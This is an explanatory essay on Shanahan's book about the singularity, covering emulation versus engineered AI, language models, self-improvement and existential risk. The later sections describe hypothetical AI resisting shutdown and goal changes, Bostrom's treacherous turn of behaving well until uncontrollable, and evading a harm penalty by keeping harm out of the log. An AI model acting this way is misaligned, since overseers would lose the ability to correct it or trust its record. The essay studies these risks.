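The publisher asks, in its description on the Penguin Random House website, whether Siri or HAL is the template for superhuman AI. HAL is the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Siri is the assistant on Apple's phones. Neither Siri nor Google Now, a rival at the time, has a body. Shanahan told Bright that such assistants were good at recognising speech but "mostly pretty dumb" at answering questions, because they only looked things up on the internet. He expected them to become more sophisticated, but was less sure that this kind of AI would reach human level.

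Shanahan's doubt came from biology. Brains evolved to help animals find food and mates and avoid predators, all of which involve moving a body. He thought even people's highest intellectual achievements might rest on their ability to handle many kinds of objects in a complicated world. If that is right, a machine that has never handled anything might lack the foundation for those achievements. He said a self-driving car has a body to some extent, because it senses its surroundings and moves through them.

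In the same interview he gave the best argument against this view. The internet holds a huge quantity of video, pictures and text about people's dealings with the world, and a machine could learn from these without dealing with the world itself. He called this "a kind of vicarious embodiment". For example, a machine could learn that cups break from people's descriptions of dropping them.

Years later, Shanahan raised a weakness of second-hand learning when discussing programs that describe images. A program that learns to say "dog" from pictures in which dogs often appear beside kennels could report a dog when there is only a kennel. A robot could walk round the kennel and look inside, but a program that has only the pictures must rely on what its data contain. More varied data can remove a particular mistake of this kind, but it is hard to know whether any remain.

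### The two routes to human-level AI

| | Whole brain emulation | Engineered AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people must understand first | Which details of a brain affect its behaviour | How a machine can learn, plan and cope with new situations |
| What they can take from nature | A complete design that already works | General ideas, such as networks of neurons and learning from reward |
| What the designer chooses | Which brain to copy, and later changes to the copy | The reward function, the training and the structure of the machine |

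Emulation's great advantage is that it copies something already known to produce intelligence. An engineer starting from scratch has no such guarantee of success, but can ignore the features a brain has only because it is alive. Dubhashi and Lappin compare this to aviation, where engineers built jets rather than machines that fly like birds. *Uploads and Emulations*, a companion page to a book on virtual humans, uses Shanahan's term "Engineering AI" for this approach and describes it as the more realistic one for the near future.

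The designer's choice is less one-sided than the table suggests. Shanahan writes, in a passage Wyatt quotes, that "the reward function of a designer brain could be tuned differently". The owners of a simulated brain could adjust many of its settings. It would still start with the drives of a mouse or a person, whereas an engineered AI starts with whatever its reward function contains. According to Perkowitz, Shanahan holds that a superintelligence's behaviour would depend on both its construction and its reward function. An engineer building from scratch has more control over both, but less reason to expect familiar behaviour.

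Shanahan seems to give emulation the larger share of the book. One Goodreads reader complained in 2019 that he spent more pages on mouse brains than on AI unlike human intelligence, although such AI already looked more likely. The criticism is fair, but it was easier to make in 2019 than in 2015.

### Two forecasts from 2017

Dubhashi and Lappin thought engineered AI had a very long way to go. They wrote that the science and technology of reinforcement learning for complex tasks were "in a thoroughly primitive state", and reported that Shanahan and DeepMind's scientists agreed. Nearly all the recent advances in deep learning had come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from many examples labelled with the right answer. Most of the world's data has no such labels. The advances were also in narrow tasks such as recognising images, and none of the programs was improving itself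 in the way I. J. Good had imagined. Dubhashi and Lappin concluded that the chance of a singularity was "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future".

In June 2017 Shanahan told Y Combinator that the fastest computers might match the brain's processing power by 2020 or 2022. He did not think this would be enough, since people would still have to find out how to use that power, and there were probably "an unknown number of conceptual breakthroughs" still to come. He said computers had more or less mastered turning speech into text, but assistants were "still way off displaying any genuine understanding of the words".

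In the same month, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a piece of text. This avoids the shortage of labels that Dubhashi and Lappin considered so important, because in any written sentence the word that actually comes next serves as the label.

Laboratories then added reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. More recently, developers have also rewarded models for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. So engineers did build a machine that learns a model from data and then learns to earn reward. It was surprising that so much of the machine's ability came from the first step, and that the data could be mostly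 text.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. That score is enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can't create new solutions. But an olympiad problem, like a game of Go, has a clear standard of success.

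Progress in common sense was less even on the road. Waymo's driverless cars, which have bodies in Shanahan's sense, began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. The next month the company recalled their software because some had driven past stopped school buses, a situation that learner drivers are taught to recognise. In October 2025 *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* still held that AI lacked common sense and that models often struggled with object permanence and causality, which was already too strong as a general description of language models.

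Dubhashi and Lappin were right about reinforcement learning in 2017, and right that AI progresses in "irregular, and often unanticipated spurts", but they were too confident that no spurt was coming. Shanahan's forecast is harder to fault because he never said how many breakthroughs he expected. The transformer may have been one of them, and learning from unlabelled text another. But he was clearly too pessimistic about assistants, which could hold a convincing conversation within six years. His earlier remark about vicarious embodiment was closer to what happened.

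Language models also complicate the comparison of the two routes. They are engineered AI, but they take far more from people than a general idea about neurons, because they learn from human writing. Writing is much easier to collect than the wiring of brains, which helps to explain why language models advanced so quickly. Learning from it also gives their designers less control than the table suggests, because someone who trains a model on a large part of the internet has chosen the method but hasn't read most of the text.

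### What Shanahan thinks language models are

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned people against describing such systems as if they were human. A language model, he explained, is a mathematical model of how words follow one another in human text. In symbols, it is a probability distribution:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

Given the first n words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model estimates which words are likely to come next. "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation, just as "little star" is a likely continuation of "Twinkle twinkle". The model performs the same operation in both cases, although only the first produces a fact about the world.

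Shanahan compares a man called Bob with a question-answering program called BOT, both of whom say that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob knows who is asking and what she wants to find out. He can look at a map, or change his mind if someone shows him he is wrong. A simple program like BOT can do none of this, so Shanahan thinks it doesn't believe anything in the full sense of the word. He accepts that a language model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, including facts about everyday life that no encyclopedia includes, but he denies that the model holds any of this knowledge as a belief.

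Shanahan found reasoning harder to judge, because the validity of a logical argument doesn't depend on its subject, and checking it requires no access to the world. Language models can often solve problems that are not in their training data, especially when the prompt includes examples worked out step by step. He attributed this to a general ability to continue patterns. Given "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", a model can complete "crick, crack ->" with "cruck". But nothing forces this process to obey the rules of logic, whereas a theorem-proving program must. He wrote that "maybe" larger models could eventually make as few mistakes as a theorem prover, but he wondered whether anyone would be able to trust them.

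He suggested placing the model inside a larger program that does follow the rules. DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, uses a similar solution in mathematics. It writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. Shanahan's worry still applies to most reasoning outside mathematics, which has no such checker.

Shanahan gave a more positive description in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), written with McDonell and Reynolds, which proposes that a chatbot plays a character. Hidden text at the start of a conversation introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character probably would. If the conversation turns into a love story or a tale about a rogue AI, the character can change with it, because the training data contain plenty of both. Microsoft's Bing chatbot did this in February 2023,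 when it told some users that it loved them and threatened others.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot, unlike most actors, doesn't know its part before it starts, and they illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. In the game, one player thinks of an object and answers the other's questions about it. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object has usually chosen nothing, and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot might name a teapot. If the player then regenerates that reply, it might name a kettle, which fits all the answers equally well. They conclude that the model holds many possible characters at once, and that the conversation gradually rules some of them out. The argument concerns models that work only through visible text. As they acknowledge, a chatbot with hidden notes could write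 down an object at the start and stick to it.

The idea of role-play also separates three kinds of falsehood. A chatbot may make something up, repeat an error from its training, or play a character who deceives. Someone can partly tell these apart by asking the same question many times. Invented answers vary widely, while a learned error stays much the same. Deceptive answers can be just as consistent, but the deception may become apparent if the questioner poses as different people, because a deceiver has to fit each lie to what the listener already knows. Shanahan and colleagues warned against taking much comfort in the idea of role-play, because a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while playing a part. They also limited their account to models without further training, and said that reinforcement learning might blur the line between the model and its characters.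 This reservation is important because nearly every commercial model has now had a lot of such training.

Some philosophers took the 2022 paper to mean that language models are nothing more than word predictors. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected that reading and regretted some of his wording. He had written that many tasks can be "reduced to" predicting the next word, and would now say "cast as". He said his question had been when it is appropriate to use a word like "belief", rather than what a model really is. In another paper of the same month, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), he and Beth Singler describe current models as "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'". The phrase comes from critics who had said in 2021 that language models haphazardly stitch together pieces of their training text.

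Shanahan's view changed most clearly on AI systems with bodies. In 2022 he considered SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to suggest useful actions and a separate system to judge which ones are possible at that moment. He concluded that people should be "just as cautious" in how they talk about such robots as about programs with no body, because the robots had still learned language from text alone and did very little with it. In 2024 he arranged systems in order, from a bare model to a chatbot, then to models that can see, models that can search the web or run code, and finally models that control a robot or an avatar. He wrote that the need for caution lessens with each step.

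Shanahan's example is a pot that may or may not be full of water. A simple chatbot can't go and look, which is the kind of behaviour that gives the word "belief" its ordinary use. Shanahan still thinks bodies matter, but for a different reason. While writing the book, he suspected that a machine might need a body to become intelligent. By 2024 he was asking what a machine must be able to do before people can say, without qualification, that it believes something.

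## An artificial worker that never sleeps: from human-level to superhuman AI

Perkowitz reports that Shanahan expects human-level AI to lead "almost inevitably" to superintelligence. One reason is that a machine with exactly the abilities of a good office worker could still get far more done, because it has no body to look after and its owners can speed it up and copy it. The other is that such a machine could work on its own design. The practical advantages follow fairly directly from having human-level AI, but the argument from self-improvement needs a further assumption, which may be false.

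### What a machine gains over an equally able person

In a passage that Wyatt quotes, Shanahan points out that a human-level AI modelled on the brain wouldn't have to find, prepare or eat food, and would sleep less than people do, or not at all. He allows that an emulated brain might still need some sleep, presumably because the copy would include whatever makes sleep necessary. This advantage is limited, because working 24 hours a day instead of eight only triples a worker's hours.

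Speed could bring much larger gains. Perkowitz notes that electronic signals take nanoseconds while the brain's take milliseconds, a ratio of about a million. A machine wouldn't necessarily think a million times faster, because simulating each neuron takes so many operations. The human-sized simulation on 14,000 GPUs ran 120 times slower than a brain. But once a machine thinks as fast as a person, its owners can make it faster by buying better chips, without understanding thought any better.

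Raising and educating each human expert takes more than 20 years, but a software expert can be copied as soon as there are computers to run the copies. Every copy starts with all the original's knowledge. It also starts with the same blind spots, so a hundred copies checking each other's work might all miss the same mistake.

Owners could also adjust the machine. Shanahan's example is caffeine, which many people take to think better. In a simulated brain, engineers could simulate its effect on the neurons without its effects on the rest of the body. They could also go beyond real drugs and change the simulation's many other settings to suit a particular task, testing each change on a spare copy and keeping the ones that helped. Caffeine makes people more alert but doesn't turn an average physicist into a great one, and nobody knows how much cleverer such tuning would make the machine.

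The last advantage is motivation. People work partly to pay for food, rest and company, and most would object to giving these up to work more. Shanahan suggests that designers could give an AI a different reward function. If finished work brings reward and rest brings none, a machine that maximises reward will choose to work whenever it can. He calls the result "a willing intellectual slave" and says it fits many corporations' idea of "the perfect employee". People's obligations to such a worker would depend largely on whether it has feelings.

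### Three thousand working years in one

A simple illustration shows how these advantages multiply. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a human-level AI, each ten times faster than a person, for 24 hours a day instead of eight:

100 copies × 10 times the speed × 3 times the hours = 3,000 working years per year

A human team of 100 would need 30 years to work the same number of hours, even if the machines were no cleverer than the people.

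Longer hours and faster thinking don't shorten every part of a project, though. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast the scientists think. Crops have to grow, builders have to put up chip factories, and an experiment in AI may occupy all the available computers for weeks. Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. One AI with the speed and hours above could do the thinking in just over three months, but the whole project would still take just over two years and three months. That is about 4.4 times faster than a person, not 30 times, and even an infinitely fast thinker could be only five times faster because the two years of waiting would remain.

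More copies would help if the experiments could run side by side, but not if each one depended on the result of the last. The team would therefore do best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where most of the work is thinking, and worst in subjects such as medicine, where it would have to wait for living things.

There is also a limit to how much speed can improve ability. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of a dog, which will never beat a decent human at chess however fast it thinks. This doesn't much weaken Shanahan's scenario, because a human-level AI can already play chess and do science, so speed would add to abilities that are already useful. The review cites Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that rate it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, and people would find it very hard to control.

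In his 2012 paper, Shanahan imagined a society of human-level AIs in a virtual world that runs much faster than real time, with no competition for food, energy or raw materials. Such a society could dramatically speed up progress, but he argued that at least one limit of human thought would remain however fast, large or numerous the minds became. On this view, the 3,000-year team could change the world without a single superhuman member, and creating one would require somebody to design a better mind.

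### The self-improvement argument

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 takes only a few lines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, worked it out more carefully. With its assumptions spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build human-level AI.
2. They will be able to improve the method they used, and so build an AI more intelligent than any person.
3. That AI will be better than people at designing AI, so it can design one more intelligent than itself.
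4. The same will be true of each successor, because every gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine.
5. Enough of these gains will add up to superintelligence.
6. Nothing will stop people or machines from using these abilities.

Chalmers bases premise 1 partly on brain emulation and partly on evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

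Premise 2 depends on how people build the AI. A learning program is easy to extend, because its makers can improve the learning method or give it more to learn from. Brain emulation is not easy to extend, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. Chalmers compares emulation with the usual way of making human-level intelligence, which is to have children, and notes that better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. He still thinks emulation would help indirectly, because researchers could modify the copies, learn from them or set them to work on AI.

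Some critics ask why the human level should matter so much to premise 3, and it may not. Chalmers says that a machine well below human level overall could start the process if it were good enough at improving itself. He also shows that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps to increase itself and other abilities rise along with it.

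Chalmers thinks premise 6 is the most likely to fail, because people might decide not to build such machines or prevent others from building them. The machines might also see no advantage in creating successors.

In Shanahan's short version of the argument, as Perkowitz reports it, engineers who build intelligence are building the very thing that does engineering, so it can start improving itself, and before long "the ordinary human is removed from the loop". Shanahan attributes that last step to the singularity hypothesis. Good was less careful and wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, although it follows only if premise 4 is true.

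### Whether each gain makes the next one as easy

Chalmers calls premise 4 the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If Iₙ is the intelligence of generation n, and gₙ is the fraction by which the next generation improves on it, then:

Iₙ₊₁ = Iₙ(1 + gₙ)

The outcome depends on how g changes. The table shows three cases, all starting with a gain of 10%. The top and bottom rows use Chalmers's figures, and the middle row is an extra case. Superintelligence here means 100 times the starting level, as Chalmers suggests.

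| Gain in each generation | Level after ten generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | 2.6 times the start | Reaches 100 times in 49 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 1.33 times the start | Reaches 100 times after about 60 billion billion generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 1.21 times the start | Never reaches 1.22 times |

In the middle row, progress never stops and there is no upper limit, but there is no explosion. Its first two gains are the same as in the bottom row, so an observer would need to see several generations of machines to tell the two rows apart.

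Chalmers finds the top row fairly plausible. He argues that a 10% gain in ability might lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and that small differences between designers can have enormous effects. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than the average person, but he helped invent the computer.

The example shows that a better designer can achieve much more with the same problem, but not that the next problem will be equally easy. Designers usually use the easy ideas first, so each generation of machines may be cleverer than the last but face harder problems. Premise 4 is true only if ability grows at least as fast as difficulty, and Good's reasoning doesn't guarantee that.

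Chalmers has a second line of defence, which is that modest gains in intelligence combined with large gains in speed would have some of the same effects. He discusses an argument from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky that speed could itself explode. Suppose AI designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster machines. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months:

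2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The number of doublings becomes infinite within four years, which the laws of physics rule out. Manufacturing would slow the process much earlier. If each new generation of chips took a year to make, no doubling could take less than a year, however quickly the designers worked. Speed would still grow exponentially but never become infinite. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) notes that many believers in a singularity argue only for exponential growth of this kind, which is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

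Dubhashi and Lappin object that believers use the smooth growth of computing power to predict the growth of AI, which comes in unpredictable spurts. This objection works well against anyone who predicts a date from a graph of chip speeds, but less well against Good, whose argument doesn't require smooth progress. If spurts come from researchers trying many ideas, AI that does the work of a few thousand extra researchers should produce them more often. The objection is stronger if a spurt depends on an experiment that takes a fixed time, or on an idea so unusual that a hundred copies of the same mind would all miss it.

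### AI research by AI in 2026

The self-improvement loop that Dubhashi and Lappin found missing in 2017 partly existed by 2026. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November, describes AI agents that write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. The institute calls this loop "recursive self-improvement" only when people play no part in it, and says there are reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

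OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it warns that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't speed up as much as coding has.

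The agents' abilities are uneven even within AI research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They do better at checking on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference, the running of trained models. If the hard quarter of a job still needs people, the speed of those people limits how fast the whole job gets done, just as slow experiments would.

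It is harder to measure how much all this speeds up progress. In May 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

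METR later found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report shortly before selling shares to the public and removed the most useful evidence from the published version.

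A doubled pace is a large effect. It supports Chalmers's idea that programming could be the ability that drives the process, but it doesn't settle premise 4. To test that premise, researchers would have to see whether the better models speed up the following year's work by as much again.

### Familiar and unfamiliar motives

The two routes to human-level AI lead to different kinds of superhuman AI. Chalmers argues that an emulation of a person would probably keep that person's basic values, though new circumstances could change the less basic ones. For example, emulations would want to survive, so they might value emulations more than biological people would. Running an emulation a thousand times faster wouldn't in itself give it new desires, so people could still understand roughly what it wanted.

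A machine designed to maximise a reward function has no such starting point. More intelligence makes it better at getting whatever the function rewards, and people could lose control of it if that differs from what they want.

The route to an AI with more familiar motives is therefore also harder to extend. Any AI based on the human blueprint would also inherit the limit on human thought that Shanahan described in 2012, while an AI without that biological heritage might overcome it. He also warned that the kindly and the psychopathic AIs of popular fiction are both human stereotypes, and that a real AI might fit neither.

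Shanahan's perfect employee doesn't fit neatly on either side. It may have begun as a copied brain, but it becomes much less predictable once a company removes its wish for rest and makes work its only pleasure. His route to AI through an upgraded mouse brain has a similar problem, because a mouse brain has no human values to preserve.

### Why companies and states would build such workers

Wyatt reports that Shanahan expects economic and political pressure, along with scientific curiosity, to push people towards human-level AI. None of these motives requires anyone to want a singularity. A company would want the tireless worker because it produces more and draws no salary, and a company that refused one would have to compete with others that didn't.

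States have a similar reason to press ahead. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent an intelligence explosion, since a foreign power might then produce one first. Chalmers adds that competition could tempt builders to ignore restrictions meant to make AI safer.

Shanahan also sees large benefits. He writes that the best way to speed up science is to "recruit, train, and apply more brilliant minds", and he hopes that human-level AI would help with climate change, poverty, cancer and dementia. This hope is reasonable where a shortage of ideas holds back progress, but cancer treatments also need trials, and poverty depends on who receives the wealth that new technology creates.

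The same scenario threatens human workers. Perkowitz reviewed Shanahan's book together with John Markoff's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which reported that automation had begun to reach white-collar jobs and that even doctors and airline pilots were not safe. Markoff preferred machines that help people to ones that replace them. Dubhashi and Lappin considered job losses a much more real danger than superintelligence, citing estimates that automation could eliminate up to half the jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden within a few decades.

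Human-level AI could, by definition, do both existing and new intellectual jobs. The usual reassurance that new technology creates new jobs, as factories did for farm workers, is therefore much weaker. People would keep intellectual work mainly where they were cheaper, where customers preferred a person, or where the law required one.

The cost of AI still gives people some protection. Shanahan's ideal employee needs no wages, but it does need chips and electricity. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, far more than almost any employer pays a person. This protection will shrink if computing gets cheaper. At OpenAI, the clearest effect of agents by September 2026 was on how researchers spent their days. They often had several agents working at once, and people still decided what was worth working on.

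## A superhuman AI with the wrong goal: the treatment of existential risk

An AI that wants only to work is convenient as long as the work is what its owner meant. Shanahan considers the danger of a much cleverer machine with the wrong goal. According to Perkowitz, he argues that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines would be "friendly or hostile", or whether people could predict their behaviour, which would depend on how engineers built them and on the reward function. Shanahan sees only a slim chance that such a machine would turn monstrous, but he thinks people must consider it because the stakes are so high.

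Even a slim chance of extinction might matter because so many lives are at stake. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015, so a one-in-a-thousand chance would mean an expected loss of 7.3 million lives, without counting anyone born later. If the chance were one in a trillion, the expected loss would be less than a hundredth of one life. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the argument depends on having a reason to think the chance isn't vanishingly small, as well as on high stakes.

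Part of the reason is that people could build a dangerous machine without meaning to, and the rest concerns goals. Jeremy Walton, who reviewed the book on Goodreads, reports that Shanahan ends by analysing how humanity could build a superintelligence inadvertently.

### How a harmless goal leads to harmful means

The best-known example is Bostrom's. Suppose a factory owner builds an AI that earns one point for every paperclip it makes. At first the factory wastes less wire and breaks down less often, as the owner hoped. As the AI becomes more capable, it can earn more points through larger plans, such as buying up steel, building more factories and designing better machines to run them. Eventually people are using most of the remaining metal, land and energy, and the reward function gives the AI no points for leaving it with them.

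The AI would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it didn't fear death or hate people. If it expects to make another billion paperclips this year, it would lose a billion points by being switched off.

Bostrom calls aims of this kind instrumental, because they are useful for reaching some other goal. He thinks very different final goals would lead to many of the same instrumental ones: staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Keeping the final goal unchanged is probably the least obvious of these. If the engineers noticed the problem and tried to reprogram the AI to make staples, it would try to stop them, because a future full of staples would contain hardly any paperclips and so score very low on its present reward function.

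Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at finding means to an end, and such skill can serve a foolish end as well as a wise one. This is his answer to the common objection that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to see that paperclips are pointless. The machine might understand that its owner never wanted what it is doing, but that understanding would not count toward its goal.

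Bostrom points out that even if the goal were limited to exactly one million paperclips, the machine could never be completely certain it had finished. If it is 99.99% sure that it has made a million good paperclips, another inspection might raise this to 99.999%. Since nothing else would increase its reward, it inspects them again and then builds better measuring instruments. A small penalty for every inspection would stop this, but the designer would have to think of it beforehand.

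### What Shanahan adds to Bostrom

Little of this was new in 2015. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* the year before, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) found in a review article that nearly all the book's core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's work earlier or at about the same time.

Shanahan adds an account of the technology. Dubhashi and Lappin complained that Bostrom's book showed "a striking lack of engagement" with AI as it existed. They thought reinforcement learning, the framework Shanahan uses for engineered AI, was perhaps the most suitable current technique for describing the paperclip machine, with the number of paperclips as the reward. A reader who has seen how a robot adds up its expected rewards can see the danger, because the sum includes only what the designer put into it and gives no weight to anything the designer forgot.

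Bostrom has much more to say about control. He considers keeping an AI in a sealed environment, limiting its abilities, and installing tripwires that would shut it down if it did something suspicious. He also discusses several ways of giving it better goals, including having it work out what people would want if they thought more carefully. Neither Perkowitz nor Wyatt mentions a comparable survey in Shanahan's book, and Wyatt presents careful design of the reward function as the book's answer to the problem. Bostrom and Shanahan also differ on policy. Goertzel reads Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps restricting it to a small group of government-approved researchers. Perkowitz quotes a more general statement from Shanahan, that "we must decide what to do with the technology".

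The most important part of Bostrom's discussion missing from Shanahan's shorter book is what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A machine with the wrong goal might behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise switch it off, and stop behaving well once they no longer could. Shanahan comes close to this point when he writes, in a passage that Walton quotes, that what matters is whether a friendly AI "continues to act in the way we would like it to" over the long run, but Bostrom explains why a long record of good behaviour might not show that it will.

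### A very large penalty for doing harm

In a passage Wyatt quotes, Shanahan considers building "something like moral constraints" into the reward function as a remedy. Any action that violated a constraint would have "an overwhelmingly negative value", so a plan that broke one unnecessarily would never be the best, and the AI would never choose it. Shanahan says this sounds like a good idea but is "surprisingly difficult to implement".

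The remedy does work if the AI is certain what counts as a violation. Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000 points. A harmful plan that earns 1,000 points is then worth −999,000 overall, and a safe plan that earns 10 easily beats it. But a real machine has to act on probabilities:

| Plan | Points earned | Chance of the penalty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe plan | 10 | 0 | 10 |
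| Harmful plan that probably doesn't count as a violation | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 − 100 = 900 |
| Useful plan with a small risk of harm | 10 | 0.001 | 10 − 1,000 = −990 |

The harmful plan scores far higher. The AI may be right to put the chance of a penalty at only one in ten thousand, because the penalty applies only to what the designers defined as harm. A rule against injuring anyone, for example, may not cover buying so much of the world's grain that people go hungry a year later. A machine that searches a very large number of plans is likely to find harms that the designers left out of their rule.

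The useful plan does as much good as the safe one and has only a one in a thousand chance of hurting somebody, but that risk is enough to make it far worse than doing nothing. Trials of new drugs often carry a bigger risk. If no completely safe plan is available, the AI does nothing.

Changing the size of the penalty doesn't solve both problems. At 10,000,000 points, the harmful plan is worth zero and loses to the safe one, but a useful plan worth 10 points is acceptable only if its chance of harm is below one in a million. At 5,000 points, the useful plan is worth 5 and the AI will carry it out, but the harmful plan is worth 999.5. An infinite penalty would be worse. A plan with a one in a billion chance of harming someone and a plan certain to kill thousands would both be worth minus infinity, so the AI would have no basis for preferring the first.

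Shanahan's use of "unnecessarily" suggests another difficulty, which is that every available plan might sometimes break a constraint. Even doing nothing breaks one if letting a patient die counts as harm. The AI then has to decide which violation is least bad, so its designers need a way to compare harms of every kind, which is much harder to write down than a short list of prohibitions.

The machine also needs a way to detect a violation, such as a camera, a log or a human inspector. If the penalty depends on what the log records, the machine can avoid it just as well by keeping the harm out of the log as by not causing the harm.

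### The benefits Shanahan hopes for

Too much caution also has a drawback, because an AI that does nothing cures nobody. The publisher's description calls the singularity an "existential opportunity" as well as an existential threat, and the title of Shanahan's last chapter, *Heaven or Hell*, covers both. According to Wyatt, Shanahan hopes faster science could help with dwindling fossil fuels and ongoing conflicts, as well as climate change, poverty and disease. Conflicts seem the least promising of these, since the two sides in a war usually want different things, and giving each a brilliant adviser might only prolong the war.

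Shanahan thinks an AI might be especially helpful if its strengths and weaknesses complemented people's. For example, it could read every paper on dementia and notice that researchers in two distant fields had found the same protein. A doctor could never read that much, but would be better at judging whether a patient could cope with a treatment.

The risk argument applies to these hopes as well, because each of them needs a reward function. An AI rewarded for reducing the number of people with cancer could do so by reducing the number of people. One rewarded for cutting carbon dioxide as quickly as possible could start by closing every power station. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for achieving a goal as written in a way its designers never intended. An AI would be valuable to cancer research largely because it could find plans that nobody had thought of, but this also means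 that nobody could list in advance all the plans it should avoid.

### Shanahan's position in 2014

Hawking gave the BBC his warning in December 2014, when asked about the new version of his speech technology, which used a basic form of AI. He feared that a full AI would redesign itself ever faster and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* presents Shanahan as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook.

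Shanahan did not dismiss Hawking's warning, though. Comparing the calm of AI researchers with the greater worry of the public, he told the BBC that "the right place to be is probably in-between those two extremes."

The researchers were calm even though they thought human-level AI was possible. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person to arrive this century, although they found it very hard to say when. Someone can expect such machines and still think they will be safe, or that there is plenty of time to make them safe.

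Shanahan's position follows from his view of the risk. A slim chance of a very large loss is a good reason for some researchers to work on the problem, but not for the public to panic. In 2018 he still said there was no need to panic, because human-level AI would require several conceptual breakthroughs. Being halfway between two groups isn't itself an argument for his position, since both could be wrong in the same direction.

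### Whether the risk is a "mere logical possibility"

Dubhashi and Lappin objected in 2017 that much, if not all, of the case for existential risk from superintelligence seemed to rest on "mere logical possibility". A machine that destroys humanity is logically possible, but so are countless other disasters, and nobody can prepare for them all. They wanted an estimate of the risk and a good understanding of the science behind it before deciding how to respond. In their view, climate change and gene editing met this standard, but AI did not.

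They were partly right. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom himself describes each combination of intelligence and goal as a logically possible agent, which leaves open how likely engineers are to build a dangerous one. Goertzel made a similar complaint in 2015, when he granted that the arguments had some logical foundation but said people often discussed the worst cases as if they were known to be likely.

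The point about instrumental goals is harder to dismiss in this way. Resources are useful for nearly every goal, so the danger doesn't depend on engineers choosing a bizarre one. If they can't specify exactly what they want, many of the goals they might specify by mistake would lead a powerful machine to take what people need. This is a claim about likelihood, but it applies only if somebody builds a very powerful machine that tries to maximise its reward.

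Goertzel questions the second condition. He thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistake a problem with maximising reward for a problem with AI in general. He prefers the account of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which intelligence organises itself and develops together with a changing environment. A mind like that might never pursue one number at the expense of everything else. But nobody would have chosen its goals, and it isn't obvious why they should suit people. In any case, AI companies later used reward heavily in training language models.

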